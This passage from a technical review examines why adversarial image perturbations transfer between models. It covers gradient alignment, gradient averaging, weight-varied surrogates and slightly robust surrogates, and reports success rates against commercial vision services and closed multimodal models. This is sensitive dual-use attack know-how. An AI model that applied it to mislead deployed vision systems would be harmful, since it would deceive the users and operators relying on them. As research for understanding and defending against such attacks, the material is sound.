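The targeted version ran for 300 steps and the untargeted one for only 10, so the true gap is probably larger than the measured one. Targeted transfer failed almost completely against the adversarially trained network. The targeted form of Liu and colleagues' older method reached the chosen class about 99% of the time on three convolutional networks, but at most 0.9% of the time on any of the four transformers.

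Wang and colleagues tested newer and older attacks under the same conditions and found that several of the newer ones did not outperform the older ones. Some published gains in transfer came from comparisons with weak baselines.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are harder to attack because they have no fixed list of classes and the companies that run the leading ones do not reveal their weights. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into features, and a language model writes text based on them. Attackers usually work with open encoders such as CLIP, changing a picture until its features resemble those of another picture they have chosen.

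Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, judge that earlier targeted attacks of this kind still have limited success against advanced closed models. Most of those attacks match a single list of features summarising the whole picture, which leaves out much of the detail in its parts. Attacks can match the parts as well, but if a part has no real counterpart in the other picture, forcing a match can exploit a resemblance that exists only in the surrogate's encoder.

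The attack by Jia and colleagues matches both the summary and groups of image patches, giving less weight to patches that have no good counterpart. It also combines several encoders and varies the picture's brightness and colour balance. Several of these changes are meant to remove the part of the perturbation that is specific to the surrogate. Jia and colleagues report that their attack outperforms earlier ones on both open and closed models. In their examples, commercial models describe the attacker's chosen content when asked about a picture that still looks like the original.

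### What the linear account leaves unexplained

The ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues tested had almost perpendicular gradients, with an average alignment between two networks of 0.01 to 0.04. This is above the roughly 0.003 expected from random directions in 150,528 dimensions, but by the formula a transferred step would still have to be 25 to 100 times as long as a direct one. Yet a single gradient step of 23 to 24 brightness levels fooled the other networks on 75% to 93% of images.

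These figures could still be consistent with the formula. With an alignment of 0.02, such a step has the same first-order effect as moving about half a brightness level along the target's own gradient, and some ImageNet networks may be that fragile. But alignment was a poor predictor of which pairs of models would transfer. The ResNets had slightly higher alignment with each other than with VGG-16, yet examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as examples made on the other two ResNets.

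The networks' boundaries were also much more alike than their gradients. In the slice along VGG-16's gradient, all five networks' regions of correct answers had similar outlines. This may be because local variations in the gradient cancel out over longer distances, so two networks could have similar average gradients along a path even when their gradients at the image are nearly perpendicular. That would fit networks that share broad slopes but differ in their fine-scale irregularities, though Liu and colleagues did not measure the average gradients.

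They did find some irregularities. VGG-16 misclassified images in a small pocket inside the region it otherwise classified correctly. The other networks had no such pocket, so adversarial examples inside it would not transfer. When they moved another image along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's classification switched from right to wrong and back more than once before staying wrong. A single flat boundary cannot produce either pattern.

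The networks also often chose the same wrong class. When two networks both misclassified an example made on VGG-16, they agreed on the wrong class between 13% and 40% of the time, out of 999 possible wrong classes. Some wrong classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle", were common in every network, but by a rough estimate this would make them agree only a few per cent of the time. Similar slopes would explain the agreement, but the networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular and so provide little evidence of similar slopes.

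One-step and iterated attacks should transfer equally well between linear models, because they would find almost the same perturbation. In the 2026 benchmark, they did not. The figures are the shares of pictures that each network got wrong, with examples made on the ResNet-50:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
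| Ten steps, without momentum | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |

The iterated attack was twice as successful as FGSM on the surrogate but less successful on every other network in the table. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the surrogate. Part of the difference may simply be that the iterated attack produces a shorter perturbation. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, while an iterated attack can move a value up and then back down.

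The first-order formula fails for random forests. A decision tree compares one input number at a time with a threshold, so its output is constant between thresholds and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The formula therefore predicts that no attack will transfer to a forest. But on the handwritten digits, small perturbations made on most of the other models were effective at fooling the forests.

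Demontis and colleagues found a tree that classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Because the attack changed almost every pixel slightly, it was likely to cross at least one such threshold on every path through a tree. On DREBIN, where the attack could change only a few features of each app, the forests were much harder to fool.

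## Does smoothing out small irregularities make adversarial examples transfer better?

Smoothing often improves transfer, sometimes by 30 percentage points or more. It's harder to say why, because many methods that smooth a surrogate also change it in other ways.

The hypothesis is easiest to see in the earlier example where each model's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, which gives an alignment of 0.10 between two models. Suppose the surrogate's private part also changes rapidly from point to point, like the slope of the ripples, while the shared part stays the same. An attacker can then compute the gradient at m nearby points and average the results. If the private parts at those points are unrelated, their average has a length of about 3/√m, and the alignment with the target's gradient becomes

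1 / ( √10 · √(1 + 9/m) )

This is 0.26 for 20 points. With a very large number it approaches 0.32, the same limit as for adding more surrogates.

Averaging gradients over nearby points helps transfer only if the part of the gradient specific to one model varies between those points. In a nearly linear random network, the average gradient would be about the same as the gradient at the original image, so the attacker would gain nothing by averaging.

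### Averaging the gradient over noisy copies

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether smoothing out small irregularities makes adversarial examples transfer better. They suspected that ordinary training produces shattered gradients, and averaged the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Eustratiadis and colleagues later used the same kind of averaging to attack defences.

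The noise had a standard deviation of 15 brightness steps, the same as the attack budget on ImageNet. In a photograph of the usual ImageNet size, the noise typically moves the image only about 15 steps in any one direction, while an FGSM perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 5,820 steps. Averaging therefore removes mainly short-range variation. It shrinks a wave that repeats every 47 steps to about 14% of its height and leaves one that repeats every 1,000 steps almost unchanged.

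Wu and colleagues found that the cosine between the surrogate's averaged gradient and the target's gradient rose steadily as they averaged over more copies. They measured it on 5,000 photographs, using a VGG network as the target and either another VGG network or a DenseNet as the surrogate.

Success rates rose as well. Both attacks in this table computed 100 gradients per image:

| Surrogate | Target | Ordinary iterated attack | With averaged gradients |
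|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 62.2% | 82.2% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-13 | 47.7% | 71.1% |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

The ordinary attack took 100 small steps, while the averaged one took five larger steps with 20 copies each. This difference probably doesn't explain the gain. In another test in the same paper, a five-step ordinary attack with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, slightly fewer than the 100-step attack did.

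The one-step results are easier to interpret because, with FGSM, averaging the gradient can change only the signs of the pixel changes, not their size. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised the transfer rate of FGSM examples made on a DenseNet and tested on a ResNet-20 from 72.0% to 90.5%. The averaged gradient must therefore have pointed in a better direction.

Averaging made almost no difference when the surrogate was LeNet, a small network with only 76.9% accuracy. Its FGSM examples fooled the DenseNet on 28.7% of images without averaging and 29.0% with it. Averaging can't uncover much if the surrogate has learned little that other models share.

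The best amount of noise differed between surrogates, with a standard deviation of about 15 steps for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161.

Wu and colleagues also found that deeper networks often made worse surrogates. On MNIST, examples from a classifier with no hidden layers fooled the other networks 63% to 64% of the time, compared with 29% to 31% for examples from a network with eight hidden layers. We would expect this if gradients shatter more with depth. But the pattern was less consistent on CIFAR-10, and Wu and colleagues say they don't fully understand it.

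*The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason why averaging the gradient over noise steadies it. If the gradient's length never exceeds I and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the averaged gradient can change by at most I · √(2/π) per unit of distance. For noise with standard deviation σ, rescaling distances gives a limit of I · √(2/π) / σ, which falls as σ grows.

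A steadier gradient isn't necessarily closer to another model's gradient, though, and in their experiments transfer depended heavily on the kind of variation used. They started with an attack that already resized, shifted and darkened its copies of the image at random. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding greyscale copies raised average transfer from 81.8% to 87.0%. Adding copies with patches pasted in from other images lowered it to 54.0%.

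### Varying the weights instead of the image

*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) seems at first to contradict these results. It added random noise to the input gradient at every step of an iterative attack, and transfer did not improve at any noise level. Adding random noise to the surrogate's weights instead improved transfer to all eight targets, by 1.1 to 20.8 percentage points.

But the noise that failed was a random vector that Gubri and colleagues added to a gradient they had already computed. This gives no new information about the function, so it can't cancel any irregularities. Wu and colleagues instead moved the image and computed a new gradient at each point, which gives information about the function nearby. Random changes to the image also helped in Gubri and colleagues' experiments, as the table below shows.

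Weight noise may help because it changes the gradient most in the directions that depend on the exact values of the weights. If the gradient for one pixel value keeps changing sign as the weights change, an iterated attack pushes that value up and down and leaves it close to where it started. A value whose gradient keeps the same sign moves all the way to the perturbation limit. The attack therefore concentrates on changes that work on many slightly different versions of the surrogate.

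The full method, LGV, looks for more useful variations than random ones. It takes a trained ResNet-50 and continues training for ten epochs with unusually large weight updates, saving four copies per epoch. Each step of the attack then uses a different one of the 40 copies, so it needs no more gradients than an attack on a single network. The table shows success rates with a budget of 4/255:

| Surrogate | Another ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 |
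|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 29.6% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| The same, with random weight noise | 60.6% | 40.5% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
| The same, with random resizing of the image | 75.0% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 15.2% |
| One network with the average of the 40 sets of weights | 84.9% | 63.9% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| All 40 copies in turn | 95.4% | 85.5% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

Purely random weight noise gave a moderate gain, smaller than random resizing did. The large gain came from the variation that training produced.

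Gubri and colleagues explain this by the width of the peaks in the loss. They plotted the loss on slices through input space and found that the original network had very sharp peaks, which attract an iterated attack. The LGV copies had much broader peaks. The target's loss had a similar overall shape but was slightly shifted, so an example on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss could easily miss the target's peak, while one on a broad peak would still have a high loss on the target.

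A flatter loss was not enough by itself. The individual copies had a flatter loss with respect to the weights than the original network, but adversarial examples made from a single copy did not transfer well. The directions in which the weights varied also mattered. When Gubri and colleagues took these variations from a separately trained network and applied them to the first network's average weights, transfer was 8.6 points higher on average than with random variations.

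These results suggest that small ripples are only part of what limits transfer. Averaging over noisy images removes a surrogate-specific part of the gradient only if that part changes between nearby points. Varying the weights can also remove a surrogate-specific slope that stays constant across the whole perturbation budget. LGV's large gains therefore suggest that some of the structure specific to a surrogate is broad. These results don't compare the two methods fairly, however, because Gubri and colleagues did not include Wu and colleagues' averaging in their comparison and used a much smaller attack budget.

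### Surrogates with a little robustness

An attacker can also train a smoother surrogate from the start. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), compared ResNet-50 surrogates adversarially trained with different budgets, measured in the Euclidean norm. A budget of 0.1 is tiny for an ImageNet photograph. It allows a typical change of about 0.07 brightness steps per pixel value, and a budget of 1 allows about 0.7 steps.

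The attacks themselves were much larger, at up to 16/255, and each aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. The table shows how often the target predicted that class:

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
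| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The best budget was about 0.1 for the convolutional targets and larger for these two transformers. Beyond that, making the surrogate more robust made its adversarial examples transfer less well. Ordinary surrogates almost never fooled adversarially trained targets in the intended way, but for these targets success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

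Springer and colleagues explain this in terms of features. They altered one image until the surrogate's internal features for it resembled those of a second image, then checked whether the target's features for the two images had become similar too. The figures are average cosines:

| Training budget | 0 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
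| ViT | 0.066 | 0.109 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

A slightly robust network seems to rely on features that many ordinary networks also use. Ordinary networks share fewer features with one another, so an attack on one may depend on a few very fragile features that another lacks. Springer and colleagues suspect that highly robust networks don't use many of the fragile features that ordinary targets rely on, so an attack on a highly robust network leaves those features unchanged.

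### Why more robustness stops helping

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same rise and fall by the surrogate's smoothness, which they measure as the largest curvature of the loss at an image, and by how closely its gradients align with the target's.

Adversarial training makes the loss smoother for a simple reason. If an unaltered training image sits at a minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero, and the most that a small perturbation of length ε can raise the loss is about

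½ · ν · ε²

where ν is this largest curvature. Training against the worst perturbation therefore penalises curvature, and more strongly for larger budgets.

Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained surrogates with Euclidean perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. As the budget increased, curvature fell steeply and then levelled off, while the alignment between the surrogates' gradients and those of ordinary target models declined gradually throughout. A small budget therefore makes the surrogate much smoother while reducing alignment only slightly, whereas larger budgets add little smoothness and reduce alignment further.

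They attribute the loss of alignment to a change in the training data. Adversarial training replaces natural images with altered ones, many of which may lie off the data manifold, and a model trained on different data learns different gradients. Other changes to the training data, especially to the labels, also reduced alignment. This supports the explanation but doesn't test whether the altered images lie off the manifold.

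The balance between smoothness and alignment also depends on the size of the attack. Zhang and colleagues tried their ImageNette examples on three commercial image-recognition services. The table shows how often the examples caused any wrong answer:

| Service | Attack budget | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 8/255 | 9.4% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| AWS | 16/255 | 13.4% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
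| Baidu | 8/255 | 30.0% | 38.2% | 22.2% |
| Baidu | 16/255 | 53.8% | 60.4% | 53.4% |
| Alibaba | 8/255 | 18.6% | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Alibaba | 16/255 | 52.2% | 82.6% | 60.0% |

With perturbations of up to 8/255, the most robust surrogate did worse than the ordinary one on all three services. At up to 16/255, it did better on two and about equally well on the third. A small perturbation mainly has to start in the right direction, but for a larger one, that direction also has to stay right further from the image.

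Correlations across many differently trained surrogates show the same shift. For a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, raising the attack budget from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered the correlation between alignment and transfer from 0.91 to 0.76 and raised the correlation between smoothness and transfer from 0.54 to 0.75.

Smoothing a surrogate without training it on adversarial examples helps to separate the two properties. The next table shows results for ResNet-18 surrogates and an ordinary VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model towards weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

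| Training of the surrogate | Alignment with VGG-16 | Transfer to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4% |
| Label smoothing (less certain training labels) | 0.047 | 45–47% |
| Penalty on the input gradient of the loss | 0.139 | 93.2% |
| Penalty on the input gradients of the logits | 0.185 | 91.3% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.196 | 94.1% |
| The last two methods combined | 0.219 | 96.6% |

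Label smoothing made the surrogate's loss smoother, but transfer fell because alignment fell much further. Penalizing the loss gradient raised transfer by about 22 points, even though alignment at the image barely changed. The gradient probably stayed useful for longer as the attack moved away from the image, since the gain can't have come from a better direction at the starting point.

Smoothing can therefore help because averaging over noisy copies brings the first gradient closer to the target's, and a smoother surrogate can keep later steps of the attack from veering off.

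### Why newer studies disagree about robust surrogates

Results from 2025 and 2026 don't agree on whether a robust model is a good surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that robust models make better surrogates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that plain PGD on a robust Swin-B transformer fooled four targets between 68.0% and 95.6% of the time. It also warns that the usual test is so permissive that a simple change of surrogate can look like a major advance in attack methods.

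By contrast, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear relationship between a surrogate model's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transfer. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, divided the ranking into ten groups and compared how well the groups' adversarial examples transferred. The correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack.

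This comparison could easily miss the effect that Springer and colleagues found. All 68 surrogates were defended models, so the comparison included no ordinary networks at the low end. A single correlation also can't show a rise followed by a fall. In the feature experiment, for example, the similarity for VGG-16 depended strongly on the training budget, but its rank correlation with the budget was almost exactly zero across all ten budgets tested.

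The choice of target also affects the results. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled an adversarially trained VGG-16 on 22.5% of images, while those made on a ResNet-18 with the same adversarial training as the target fooled it on 69.6%. A study with many robust targets will therefore tend to favour robust surrogates. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues provides little evidence on this question because its main surrogate was an ordinary network, but its targeted attack failed on an adversarially trained target, which is consistent with Springer and colleagues' results.

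*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied smoothness differently, by adjusting a parameter in fine-tuned CLIP models that controls the strength of their bias toward simple functions. It made 5,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images on each version. Those from the versions with the strongest bias transferred best to both targets. The paper interprets one exception to the general pattern as a sign that extra robustness can hurt transfer.

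Most of these findings are compatible if a small amount of robustness in the source model works best against ordinary targets, and a larger amount works best against robust targets or with large attack budgets. Nobody has yet tested this by varying source robustness, target robustness and attack budget in one experiment.

### Do the irregularities cause the vulnerability?

Better transfer after smoothing is mostly evidence that fine-scale structure obscures a direction the networks share. When Wu and colleagues averaged the gradient, they changed only the direction of the attack and left both networks as irregular as before. The attack fooled the target more often, even though the attacker had no information about the target's own small irregularities and so could not aim at them. The extra successes must therefore come from broad slopes that the two separately trained networks share.

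This reasoning applies only to perturbations that transfer. Wu and colleagues also split ResNet-34's gradient at one image into the averaged gradient and a leftover part at right angles to it. A small move in either direction fooled ResNet-34. DenseNet-121 misclassified the image after a small move along the averaged gradient, but still classified it correctly after a large move along the leftover. The leftover was therefore a real weakness of ResNet-34 that DenseNet-121 did not share.

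It's less clear that this weakness was fine-scale. Moving along a pure ripple alternately raises and lowers the loss, so it soon stops helping the attack. For the leftover direction to reach an error, either the boundary must have been extremely close or the direction must have included a sustained slope that other models didn't share. The same question remains open for Nakkiran's examples.

Slightly robust surrogates can't settle the question, because adversarial training changes which features a network uses as well as how smooth it is. A better test would compare, within one network, the distance to the decision boundary along the averaged gradient with the shortest distance that any attack can find. If the two were nearly equal, the small irregularities would add little to the network's vulnerability. If the shortest route were much shorter, structure specific to that network would account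 for some of the difference, and the next step would be to check how much of that route's advantage disappears under small shifts of the image.
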